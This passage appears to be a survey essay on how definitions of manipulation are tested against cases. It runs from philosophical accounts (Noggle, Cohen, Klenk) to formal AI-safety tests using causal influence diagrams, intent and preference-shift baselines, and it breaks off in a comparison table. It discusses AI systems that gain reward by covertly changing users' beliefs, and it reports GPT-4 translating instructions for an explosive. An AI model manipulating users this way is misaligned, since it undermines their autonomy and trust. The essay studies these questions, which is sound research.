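# Test cases that formal definitions of manipulation must classify

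## How a definition of manipulation is tested against cases

Roughly, to manipulate people is to influence what they believe, feel or do by means other than good reasons or force. The word also has an older, physical sense, as when a doctor manipulates a broken bone. The psychological sense first appeared in written English in 1828, according to Shlomo Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the opening chapter of a book-length theory of manipulation. Philosophers began writing papers on the concept only in the 1970s. Interest grew when governments adopted "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, and again with online platforms and AI systems, which can influence people in ways that nobody planned. Lawmakers now want to restrict manipulation by AI, and some engineers want to design systems to prevent it. Both need to know what manipulation is, but no definition is generally accepted.

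### Persuasion, coercion, deception

Most attempts to define manipulation start from related forms of influence. Rational persuasion offers reasons and leaves the target (the person whose beliefs, feelings or choices someone is trying to influence) to weigh them. Coercion works by force or the threat of it. In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein stretches "coercion" a little to cover an employer who will fire you unless you work on Saturdays. Deception means intentionally causing a false belief, which is possible without lying. For example, a seller can truthfully cite "dozens of satisfied customers" for a painkiller when there is no evidence that it works.

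The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with Tonya, who plans to do Y, and Irving, who wants her to do X. Irving has tried giving reasons and will not use force. The entry lists ten things he might do instead. For example, he could charm her, exaggerate the merits of X, make her feel guilty for preferring Y, or nag. He could make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. He could also warn her that her friends will scorn her, or make it clear that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship. The entry claims only that each tactic could reasonably count as manipulation, and the details matter. If Y is seriously immoral, making Tonya feel guilty about it may not be manipulative.

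Of these tactics, the exaggeration and the induced self-doubt are trickery and close to deception, while nagging and emotional blackmail are pressure and closer to coercion. Cohen has a good counterexample to the view that all influence falls on one scale of pressure, with persuasion at the bottom, manipulation in the middle and coercion at the top. A gang member stops you in an alley and says he will beat you up unless you hand over your shoes. In the same alley, a rich man who enjoys toying with people offers you a million dollars for them. You may well find the offer harder to resist, even though the threat is the coercive one.

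Defining manipulation as any influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion includes too much. Someone who dresses up for a job interview forces nobody and gives the interviewer almost no evidence of what they are like from day to day, but hardly anyone would call that manipulation.

### What a case can show

The interview argument is an example of what philosophers call the method of cases. As *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) describes it, someone proposes conditions meant to be necessary and sufficient for manipulation, and others look for real or imagined situations that the conditions classify wrongly. A false positive is an innocent influence that meets the conditions, which shows that they are not sufficient. A false negative is a case of manipulation that does not meet them all, which shows that at least one is not necessary.

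Fixing one kind of error in a definition often produces the other. For example, suppose we define manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reason. If "bypass" is meant literally, as in popular stories about subliminal advertising, none of Irving's ten tactics qualifies, because Tonya is still deliberating throughout. Loosening the definition to cover any non-rational influence would include Irving's tactics, but it would also include wearing a suit to an interview.

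Testing a definition this way requires some cases whose verdicts nobody seriously disputes. The usual example of clear manipulation is Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*. He convinces Othello that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful by using insinuations and a misplaced handkerchief and by exploiting Othello's jealousy, and Othello kills her. Wearing a suit to a job interview serves as an example of innocent influence, though Cohen grants that under some descriptions even dressing up could be manipulative.

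Almost any serious definition of manipulation will cover Iago, because he deceives, hides what he is doing, means harm, and inflames an emotion that the facts do not warrant. His case can therefore rule out bad definitions, but it is little help in choosing between decent ones. To find out which of these features matters, we need a matched pair of cases that differ in one fact. If our judgement changes between the two cases but the definition classifies them the same way, the definition is missing something.

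Cohen tests a definition by the philosopher Moti Gorin against two versions of a case. David wants to date Dina's friend, who keeps turning him down. He hopes the friend will come to a party if Dina does, so he tells Dina, truthfully, that she could do some excellent networking there. In the first version, Dina has asked him whether she should go. In the second, he approaches her unasked, and he knows she is interested in him, so his suggestion will sound like more than advice. Cohen judges the first version innocent and the second manipulative. David's motive is the same in both, and Gorin's definition covers the influencer's motives in detail but not who spoke first or what Dina feels.

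The trouble is that two facts changed. Separating them gives four versions, and Cohen's verdicts cover two.

| | Dina has no interest in David | Dina is interested, and David knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Dina asks for advice | Innocent (Cohen) | Open |
| David offers it unasked | Open | Manipulative (Cohen) |

Any two cells that share a side form a proper matched pair. Both open versions look fairly harmless. If they are, it takes both facts together to make David manipulative.

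### Manipulative, wrong, successful

When people disagree about a case, some may be asking whether an influence is manipulation while others are asking whether it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates these questions by changing its own example so that Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is the interrogator who needs to find out where. Many of us would say Irving is justified in playing on her guilt and fear, but he is still manipulating her.

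An act can also be wrong without being manipulative. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, holds that to act manipulatively is to try to lead someone away from the beliefs, desires or emotions you think are right for them. (Robert Noggle also wrote the encyclopedia entry, so its author has proposed one of the competing definitions.) On this view, a cynic who stirs up racial fear without believing what he says is manipulating people, but a sincere racist who does the same is not. Noggle adds that the sincere racist may be doing something worse. You can reject his verdict on the racist and still accept that judging an act vile does not settle whether it was manipulative.

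Some philosophers make wrongness part of the definition of manipulation, so that "manipulative" works like "cruel". Jongepier and Klenk report Allen Wood's objection that "it can be manipulative" ought to be an informative answer when someone asks what is wrong with social media. It would not tell us much if manipulation simply meant a bad kind of influence. Sunstein also prefers to define manipulation first and judge it afterwards. If wrongness is left out of the definition, a defender of a very wide definition can say that dressing up for an interview is a harmless sort of manipulation. The encyclopedia's reply that we would still want to know what separates the harmless sort from the rest seems right.

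Definitions also differ on whether manipulation must succeed. Noggle models manipulative action on lying, which doesn't require that anyone believe the lie. One of his cases is Satan tempting the fasting Christ to turn stones into bread, which he counts as manipulative action even though it fails. Martin Wilkinson's definition, which Cohen quotes, requires "intentionally and successfully influencing someone". These positions conflict less than they seem to, because we can say that Irving acted manipulatively even if he failed to influence Tonya, whereas "Irving manipulated Tonya" normally implies that he succeeded. A definition based on how far the target has shifted fits the second expression, so it will always exclude failed attempts.

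### How much a counterexample counts

Whether a false positive is reason to abandon a definition depends on what the definition is for. Michael Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, distinguishes two standards. On the narrow standard, a good definition captures all and only the cases of manipulation, whether or not anyone can use it. On the broad standard, we also ask what happens when people adopt it: whether designers can turn it into requirements, what regulation it leads to, and which dangers it makes people look for. Klenk compares definitions to searchlights. A team that thinks of manipulation as hidden influence will look for what users cannot see. A team that thinks of it as social pressure may worry more about a health assistant that tells a user "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal", even though nothing need be hidden.

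Suppose an assistant sends 1,000 messages, of which 20 are manipulative. A wide definition flags all 20 but also flags 100 innocent messages. A tight definition flags no innocent messages but misses 8 of the 20. Both fail the narrow standard, under which a single misclassified message is enough to show that a definition is wrong. Under the broad standard, we compare how bad their errors are. If one missed manipulation is as bad as 50 false alarms, the tight definition's 8 misses are as bad as 400 false alarms, so the wide definition is better with only 100. If a miss is only as bad as five false alarms, the 8 misses are as bad as 40, and the tight definition is better.

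Klenk discusses a deliberately wide definition of manipulation that Kenton and colleagues proposed for language models in 2021, arguing that covering more phenomena makes for a safer design. They conceded that it might be too wide. Klenk worries that such a definition overburdens designers and obscures what manipulation is, but he leaves open how far practical considerations should outweigh accuracy. The broad standard carries another risk, which he does not press, that anyone can dismiss an awkward case by saying the definition is useful. That defence is only worth something if they say what the definition is useful for and which errors they are willing to accept.

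### If there is no definition to find

A minority of philosophers think the search for a definition is misconceived. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation goes with a loose set of features, such as deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, develops the idea with ten criteria, including exploiting a psychological vulnerability, lack of transparency, making the target a pawn in a larger plan, and influencing someone in a way they had little reason to expect. An influence that meets more of the criteria is closer to the prototype, and there is no sharp border. Cohen's main argument comes from cases like David's. He says we already need a practical sense of what manipulation is to apply the best definitions correctly, so the definition cannot be what guides us.

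Others are sceptical for practical reasons. Sunstein doubts that one definition will cover every case. He offers two, and thinks an approximate one is good enough for deciding what the law should cover. Anne Barnhill proposes identifying the specific feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether influence with that feature is objectionable. Sophie Gibert holds that wrongful manipulation is always wrong because it infringes some other right, so ethics does not need a definition. Jongepier and Klenk question the evidence, pointing out that the intuitions in this literature may be peculiar to philosophers from rich Western societies and that surveys of laypeople have problems of their own.

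If Ackerman and Cohen are right, a single counterexample is not enough to refute a definition of manipulation. Cohen says we should expect some vagueness in any account of a social phenomenon, including his own. But some cases are still clear, and a definition is a bad one if it implies that Iago is not a manipulator. Jongepier and Klenk, borrowing a comparison from Sophie Grace Chappell, remark that geologists study mountains even though nobody has necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mountain.

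Matched pairs hold up even better, because they show which facts change our judgement. Barnhill recommends finding this out, and a theory like Cohen's needs the same information. However, if manipulation is a cluster of features, a fact can matter only in combination with others, as seems to happen with David and Dina. A single pair then shows a fact's effect against one background, and the effect may differ against another.

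Part of the exercise doesn't depend on intuition. Someone with no view about the true nature of manipulation can still work out from a definition's wording what it implies about David. An engineer who trains a system against that definition will inherit its false positives and false negatives whether or not the concept has an essence.

### Cases as diagrams

Those implications are easier to work out when the case is stated precisely. For AI systems, a common tool is the causal influence diagram, which uses arrows and probabilities to show how a system's decision affects other variables and its own reward. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a system that chooses posts for a user. A decision node represents what the system chooses, here the posts $a_t$ at time $t$. A chance node represents something the system does not set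 directly, here the user's state $s_t$, and gives the probability of each possible value given the nodes that point to it. A utility node represents the reward $r_t$, perhaps a click. An arrow means that one node directly affects another, except that an arrow into a decision node means the system can observe the variable at the arrow's start before it chooses. A policy, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, gives the probability of each choice for each state the system might observe, and training aims to find a policy with a high expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$. Arrows run from $a_t$ to the user's next state $s_{t+1}$ and from there to $r_{t+1}$, so the system can increase its later reward by changing the user now. Carroll and colleagues stress that a system can have this incentive without acting on it. A matched pair can be made by deleting the arrow from $a_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, keeping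 everything else the same, and checking which definitions then classify the case differently.

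## The competing definitions, stated as conditions to check

Under the simplest formal definition of manipulation, a system manipulates if it could earn more reward by changing a person. A causal influence diagram shows where this incentive exists. Other definitions add a condition about why the system acts, how much the person changes, or how the influence works on the person's mind.

A harmless example helps show what the causal definitions cover. Suppose a tutoring program chooses a lesson for a pupil, and its reward is the pupil's score on a later test. The pupil scores 80 after the best lesson and 50 after an idle lesson that teaches nothing. (All numbers in this example are invented.) In the causal diagram, one arrow runs from the lesson to the pupil's knowledge and another from knowledge to the score. Teaching someone well is clearly not manipulation, so a definition that classifies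 this tutor as manipulative gives a false positive.

### Incentives to change the target

The incentive test comes from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, who defined what they call an instrumental control incentive. Write $D$ for the system's decision, $\mathbf{pa}^D$ for what it observes before deciding, $X$ for a variable it might influence, and $\mathcal{U}$ for its total reward. The system has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some decision $d$ gives

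$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\right].$$

The right side is the ordinary expected reward. On the left, $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have taken if the system had chosen $d$, and $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the reward when $X$ takes that value and everything else stays as the optimal policy leaves it. For the tutor, $X$ is the pupil's knowledge and $d$ is the idle lesson. If we keep the best lesson in place but give the pupil only the knowledge the idle lesson would have produced, the score falls from 80 to 50, so the two sides differ and the incentive exists.

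To get a test for manipulation, we require $X$ to be something about the target, such as a belief, a preference or a choice.

One quick check uses only the diagram's arrows. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the reward. "Admits" means only that some choice of probabilities and rewards would create the incentive. If every available lesson taught the pupil equally well, the path would still be there, but the tutor would gain nothing by picking one lesson over another. The diagram alone therefore cannot show that a system has the incentive, but a missing path rules it out whatever the probabilities and rewards are.

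Applying the full definition requires the diagram, the probabilities and the reward, but not access to the system's internals. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers often know the arrows because they built the objective. But the arrows don't show which of two incentives is stronger, and diagrams are poorly suited to representing causal relations that change over time.

The definition excludes side effects. If the lessons also made the pupil anxious, and the anxiety did not affect the score, the tutor would have no incentive to cause it, even if every optimal policy caused it.

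The incentive condition's best-known weakness, which Carroll and colleagues stress, is that a system can have an incentive without acting on it. The condition concerns optimal policies, so a badly trained tutor that always picks the idle lesson has the same incentive as a good one.

### Intent

To know why a system acted, we need a definition of intent. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from a counterfactual. Roughly, someone who performs an action intends an outcome if they would not have performed the action had it made no difference to whether the outcome occurred.

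They introduce the problem with two trolley cases from moral philosophy. In both, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. In the "loop" version, the side track rejoins the main line before the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. People usually judge pulling the lever to be less permissible in the loop. The counterfactual explains why the versions might differ. On the ordinary side track, you would still pull the lever if doing so had no effect on the man's fate. In the loop, you would have no reason to pull it if it had no effect on whether the trolley hit him.

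To apply this definition, we need the agent's epistemic state: the causal models it considers possible, the probability it gives each, and the utility it assigns to outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent maximises expected utility, so we can work out what it would have done otherwise.

They also define intending a particular outcome, as opposed to only intending to influence a variable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) restates this definition as three conditions: the agent must intend to influence the variable, the outcome must be possible under the agent's policy, and the outcome must be optimal. Ward and colleagues object to the last condition. Suppose the pupil has occasionally seen the test beforehand and then scores 100 whatever the lesson. The definition seems to get the tutor's intentions backwards here. It implies that the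 tutor intends the 100, which is the best outcome but which the tutor has no influence over, and doesn't intend the 80 that its lesson normally produces, because 80 is not the best outcome.

Ward and colleagues replace this with a definition that says, informally, that an agent intended an outcome if a different action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to produce that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends them to grow.

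Their Definition 6 makes this exact. The agent follows policy $\pi$ and intentionally causes an outcome $O$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{U} U\right] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[\sum_{U} U_{Y_{\pi \mid W}}\right].$$

The terms are as follows.

- The left side is the expected total reward from the policy the agent actually follows.
- $\hat{\pi}$ is something else the agent could have done. It comes from a reference set that whoever applies the definition has to specify.
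- $Y$ is a group of outcomes that together might have been the agent's reason. It must include $O$.
- $W$ says in which settings we guarantee each of those outcomes. A setting is one full assignment of the background facts that the model leaves to chance.
- $Y_{\pi \mid W}$ means that, in those settings, we fix the outcomes at the values $\pi$ would have given them.
- The right side is therefore the expected reward from the alternative policy, with the outcomes in $Y$ thrown in for free.

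For the tutor, the left side is 80, with the idle lesson as the alternative. If the pupil is guaranteed the knowledge that the best lesson would have given, the idle lesson also earns 80. Since $80 \leq 80$, the tutor intends the pupil to know the material. Suppose the best lesson features a cartoon owl, and the pupil grows fond of it. If the pupil is guaranteed that fondness instead, the idle lesson still earns 50. Since $80 \leq 50$ is false, the fondness is a side effect.

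The inequality would also hold if $Y$ contained both knowledge and fondness, so fondness would again count as intended. Ward and colleagues therefore require $Y$ to be minimal, meaning that removing any outcome from it would break the inequality. They allow $Y$ to contain several outcomes because some outcomes motivate an action only in combination. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but she would rather keep the money if she had only one of these reasons. She intends all three outcomes, but not the newsletter she gets signed up for. The settings must be minimal too, which handles the case of the pupil who had already seen the test.

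The model must represent the world as the agent believes it to be. For example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him when he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian is his uncle, but Louis doesn't know that. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

Ward and colleagues define intention, not manipulation. Their definition becomes the intent test when the outcome $O$ is a change in the target's beliefs, feelings or choices. They prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. The incentive test has the same requirement, so if an arrow on the only such path is deleted, the system meets neither test. Unlike the incentive test, the intent test depends on the policy the system actually follows and on what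 it believes, so the badly trained tutor with the idle lesson meets the incentive test but not the intent test.

A definition that uses intent alone still counts the good tutor as a manipulator, along with anyone who gives directions to a stranger, because both intend to change what someone believes. The definition also covers only direct intent. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car, he does not intend to destroy the car, because he would have lit the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The definition likewise misses a manipulator who foresees a change in the target's mind and merely accepts it.

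### Reading intent from behaviour

Nobody can easily inspect the beliefs of a large neural network, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a model of the world as it really is, and let $\Gamma$ be a function that gives the policy the system would adopt under any intervention in that world. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if

$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma\left(\mathcal{M}_{Y_{\pi \mid W}}\right),$$

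with the same minimality requirements as before. In practice, we guarantee the outcome and watch whether the system changes what it does. We do not need to know its goals. Ward and colleagues prove that this matches the belief-based definition if the system acts optimally under every intervention and departs from a policy only for a strict gain.

This definition of intention has been applied to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In the default version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters guaranteed the coin by placing it directly in front of an agent trained on that version, the agent still carried on to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course, so by this definition it intended to get the coin.

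The language model GPT-4 gave a similar result. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, it told them to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it advised them to chew one unless they were allergic. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to call an ambulance.

Another of their examples shows how the method can fail. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user made the same request and added that they already knew how to make it. A more natural explanation is that the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. A naive reading instead implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive, because its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed. Telling a system that an outcome has already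 happened can also give it other information. Testing for manipulation by telling an assistant that the user already agrees with it raises the same difficulty.

Under the behavioural definition, even a thermostat can count as intending to warm a room, because it stops heating once we guarantee that the room is warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may cover a very broad range of adaptive systems, and they consider it more appropriate to attribute intentions to systems that are better modelled as rational agents.

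### Distance from a baseline

We can also leave aside what the system is after and measure what happens to the target. Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues took this approach in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They proposed estimating how a policy would shift users' preferences before deploying it, and penalising shifts that stray too far from ones considered safe, such as those that would have occurred without the system's influence. In general form, the baseline test is

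$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[d\left(s_t^{\pi}, s_t^{0}\right)\right] > \varepsilon.$$

Here $s_t^{\pi}$ is the target's state at time $t$ under the system's policy, $s_t^{0}$ is the state at the same time in the baseline, $d$ measures the distance between them, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of shift we tolerate. To apply the condition, we need a way to measure the target's state and a model of how that state would have developed in the baseline, which we never observe.

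The choice of baseline can decide the result. If the pupil would otherwise have had no lessons, the tutor raises the score from 50 to 80, a shift of 30. If the pupil would otherwise have used a textbook and scored 70, the shift is 10. With a tolerance of 20, the tutoring counts as manipulation under the first baseline but not the second, although the tutor does the same thing in both cases. The test can also miss real manipulation, because someone who tricks you into a choice you would have made anyway has not shifted you.

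Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt made a related proposal in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call a part of the world "delicate" if a system should not use it as a means to an end, and a person's beliefs or preferences are a natural example. Writing $S$ for the delicate state, one can replace the usual objective with

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathcal{U}_{S_0}\right],$$

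where $S_0$ is the value the delicate state would have had in the baseline. The system then earns only the reward it would have earned if the person had developed as in the baseline, so it gains nothing by changing them. This removes the incentive without limiting the shift, since the system may still change the person as a side effect. The distance test limits the shift whatever its cause.

Definitions based on incentive, intent or distance from a baseline can therefore all count an honest tutor as a manipulator, since good teaching also changes people, perhaps on purpose and perhaps for gain. To exclude the tutor, a definition needs a further condition on how the change comes about.

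### Adding covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues, whose 2023 paper supplied the recommender diagram, found that the possible notions of manipulation depend on four factors, or axes:

- **Incentives:** does the system gain by changing the person?
- **Intent:** is that gain part of why it acts as it does?
- **Covertness:** is the person unaware of the influence?
- **Harm:** does the influence leave the person worse off?

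A definition can require any selection of these, which gives fifteen possibilities before anyone has decided how to measure a single axis.

In the early preprint, Carroll and colleagues picked one of the fifteen. They called a system manipulative when it behaves "as if it were pursuing an incentive" to alter a person or another agent, and does so on purpose and covertly. They did not require harm. This definition excludes the tutor as long as the pupil can see what the lessons are doing. In the published version, they report that there is no consensus definition and that the tools for measuring manipulation are unreliable. The change seems wise, because the proposal depended on the words "as if". Ward and colleagues complain that it isn't clear what it means to act as if one were pursuing an incentive, and they offer their behavioural definition to avoid this problem.

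Each condition added to a definition with "and" removes some false positives but risks adding false negatives. A definition that requires covertness excludes nagging, because nagging is open. Requiring harm excludes cases where someone is manipulated for their own good, which most people think is possible. A harm condition also needs a standard of what is good for the person, and people who disagree about that standard will disagree about what counts as manipulation.

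Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, join their conditions mostly with "or". On their definition, a language agent's communication is manipulative if:

1. the human registers something from the agent; and
2. the human responds in a way that
   - benefits the agent, and
   - results from bypassed rational deliberation, or from a faulty mental state the human has adopted, or from pressure, meaning that the human faces a cost from the agent for not doing what it says.

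Kenton and colleagues require a benefit to the agent to separate manipulation from error. A false or upsetting output that does nothing for the system's objective is a mistake, and designers would fix it differently. We can often look up an AI system's objective, so benefit can mean a higher reward or a lower loss. In discussing deception, they add that benefit could instead mean success at whatever goal we infer from the system's behaviour outside its training conditions. They do not require intent, since it is hard to attribute to existing systems. To apply the definition, we need to know the objective and enough psychology to say which cause produced the person's response.

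Kenton and colleagues concede that the definition is very wide. It can cover graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, jokes that work by briefly creating a false belief, and stories with unexpected plot twists. They suggest that some entertainment might fall outside the definition if the agent makes clear that it is entertaining.

Klenk objects that a definition made of alternatives inherits the false positives of each one and leaves designers without a common remedy, since a disclaimer may deal with hidden influence but does nothing about pressure. The complaint about remedies is fair, but it assumes that a common remedy exists. If trickery and pressure are different, a definition that lists them separately is accurate.

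### Influence the target cannot see

The three alternatives in that definition come from philosophical theories about how manipulation works on a person. So does covertness, which some philosophers treat as the sole defining feature of manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation in 2019 as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. The second condition is important because people overlook many influences they would notice if they paid attention.

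Before applying the test, we have to decide what must be hidden. Klenk lists the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and the way the influence was produced. If the last counts, any AI-written message that doesn't disclose its origin is manipulative. Other authors apply the secrecy condition to the influencer's purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Radim Belohrad, who holds that manipulators always project false intentions, and Gregory Whitfield, who requires only methods that make the real intention deniable.

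Alan Strudler's condition, which he offers as sufficient for manipulation, is the easiest to test by experiment. It is met when an influence works *only because* the target is unaware of how it works. We could explain the influence to some people and not to others, and see whether it still works on those who know. This condition is narrower than simple unawareness, because a person can be unaware of an influence that would have worked equally well if they had understood it.

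Nagging and guilt trips are the standard counterexamples to the claim that manipulation must be hidden, because people usually notice them. Klenk adds the "roach motel", a service that is easy to join and tedious to cancel, whose victims often know exactly what is happening to them. He also objects to the claim on moral grounds. If manipulation must be hidden, exposing it ends it, which encourages us to train potential victims to be more alert when we should be regulating manipulators.

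Two recent documents on AI loosen the condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. People who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may therefore still count as manipulated if they don't understand how. The word "full" makes this definition very wide, since few of us fully understand how anything influences us. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies forms of emotional manipulation by language models, treats hiddenness as a matter of degree and as one of several features, not all of which are required for manipulation. The taxonomy also separates identifying manipulation from judging whether it is wrong. This brings it close to Cohen's cluster view, and like that view, it doesn't tell an engineer how much hiddenness is too much.

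### Influence that gets round reason

The bypassing test requires that the influence not pass through the target's rational deliberation. Read literally, it excludes nearly all manipulation, but a loose reading would include wearing a suit to an interview. Several other readings fall between these. For example, Eric Cave defines "motive manipulation" as influence that engages unconscious motives, though he doesn't claim that all manipulation works this way.

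If bypassing reason means bypassing *conscious* deliberation, ordinary testimony is another false positive. We accept most of what people tell us at face value when the source seems credible. Klenk points out that we don't do this consciously, and that it would be odd to call it manipulation. He makes a similar point about mental shortcuts, which can be a rational way to decide. If we recognise only one of two options, and recognition usually goes with quality, it makes sense to pick that one.

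A natural repair requires that the influence make deliberation worse. Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or some kinds of it, uses non-rational means that worsen the target's deliberation. Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as especially sophisticated, requires the influencer to interfere intentionally with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they fall short. They may fail to do what they have reason to do, or they may do it for the wrong reason. The second possibility means that someone can be manipulated into making the right choice. On this view, a manipulator uses our rational capacities against us rather than bypassing them.

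*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adopts a definition in which manipulation means influencing someone's decisions by deliberately circumventing *or depreciating* their capacity to reason. Deception is a special case of manipulation, and harmfulness is part of the definition.

To apply any of these definitions, we need to know how the influence worked in the target's mind. The repaired versions also need a standard of good reasoning, which is their main weakness. Reasons can be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, and the same influence may help someone respond to one kind while making it harder to respond to another.

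### Mistakes

Noggle's 1996 theory gives more specific standards. A belief falls short of its ideal if it is false, attention falls short if too much of it goes to something less relevant, and an emotion falls short if it does not suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of what the manipulator considers ideal, so the sincere racist does not count as one. Hanna prefers objective standards. Anne Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent about which standards apply, and adds the condition that falling short is typically or probably not in the target's interest.

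This theory has trouble with pressure, because if Irving threatens to sulk and Tonya gives in, she may have no false beliefs and no inappropriate feelings. Noggle's 2025 Mistake Account defines manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake. Besides the faulty mental states that trickery produces, it adds a kind of mistake that covers pressure, the akratic choice, in which someone acts against their own better judgement.

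Not all manipulative pressure probably works like this. Suppose Tonya decides that an evening of Irving's sulking would be worse than doing X, and she is right. She has followed her judgement, but Irving still seems to have manipulated her.

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, raises a different objection to the 1996 version. In Klenk's example, a politician who doesn't care about the environment notices that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office. Klenk counts this as manipulation, but the voters accept sound arguments for a true conclusion, so it is hard to find a faulty state that the politician tried to induce. I would not give the example much weight, since one could say that the politician is merely insincere, or that the voters were misled about the politician.

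The requirement of an attempt is a bigger problem for AI systems. Klenk describes software that automatically tests several web designs and keeps whichever sells the most. The winner may contain a manipulative trick that nobody intended. To apply the 1996 theory, we must know what the influencer was trying to do and which mental states the influencer regarded as faulty, but in this case there may be no such intention or judgment.

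### Pressure

Other philosophers treat manipulation as a kind of pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but agrees for the sake of the relationship. Refusing would be awkward and difficult, but not overwhelmingly so.

The pressure test has two conditions: the influencer makes things worse for a target who doesn't comply, and the pressure falls short of coercion. For Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, pressure becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that we could not reasonably expect any rational person to resist them. To apply the test, we need to know what the target expects to happen if they refuse and how bad that would be for them.

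Manipulation doesn't always involve pressure, since Othello faces no penalty for disbelieving Iago's insinuations. Most authors who discuss pressure claim only that it is sufficient for manipulation. Even that looks too strong, because a library's late fines also impose a modest penalty for not complying, and they aren't manipulative. In 1978, Joel Rudinow counted pressure as manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a weakness that he believes will leave the target unable to resist. This restriction excludes the library, but applying it requires knowing what the influencer thought about the target.

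### Indifference to reasons

Klenk replaces the bad intention in these theories with a missing one. On his account, an influence is manipulative if:

1. it aims at some goal; and
2. the aim of revealing reasons to the target does not explain why the influencer chose this means of pursuing it.

The goal can be the function of a piece of software, such as producing a certain behaviour, so the definition can apply to systems without intentions. Klenk's definition gives the same answer for the software that picks the best-selling design and the politician with the good arguments, because in neither case was the method chosen to help people see their reasons.

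Revealing reasons, as he explains in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, means making it more likely that people do what their reasons support *because* they recognise those reasons. A picture or a display of emotion can do this as well as an argument can. In that manuscript he tries to state the theory as two conditionals, and says that a manipulator violates at least one of them:

- If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different method.
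- If the influencer had chosen the method, it would have revealed reasons to the target.

The first conditional captures the idea well, but the second is less successful. Klenk adds the second so that you could still manipulate Mr Spock even if you could influence him only by written proofs, which always reveal reasons. But proofs that always reveal reasons also satisfy the second conditional, so you violate neither. The second conditional also classifies someone who sincerely tries to explain something and fails as a manipulator. The later two-condition version avoids both problems, so it is the better one to use.

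The indifference test requires finding out why the influencer chose the method. Klenk suggests working out what a system would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons to this particular user, then comparing that with what it did produce. A discrepancy would suggest indifference.

This check and the definition can give different results in the tutor case. The tutor's best lesson may be the one a devoted teacher would have chosen, in which case there is no discrepancy. But the tutor picked the lesson because it raises scores, and would have picked a memory trick if that raised them more. It therefore manipulates the pupil by the first conditional, and apparently by the second of the two conditions. Klenk acknowledges the general risk that generative AI systems will count as manipulative by definition, which would make the label useless for telling good uses from bad ones. Whether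 they do may depend on whether training can give a system something that deserves to be called the aim of revealing reasons.

### The conditions side by side

| Definition | Conditions | What one must know |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive test | The system can change its expected reward by changing the target's mental state or behaviour | The causal diagram, its probabilities and the reward |
| Intent test | The change in the target is part of the reason the system follows its policy | The system's beliefs, its utilities and its alternatives |
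| Intent test, behavioural version | The system acts differently once the change in the target is guaranteed | How the system responds to interventions |
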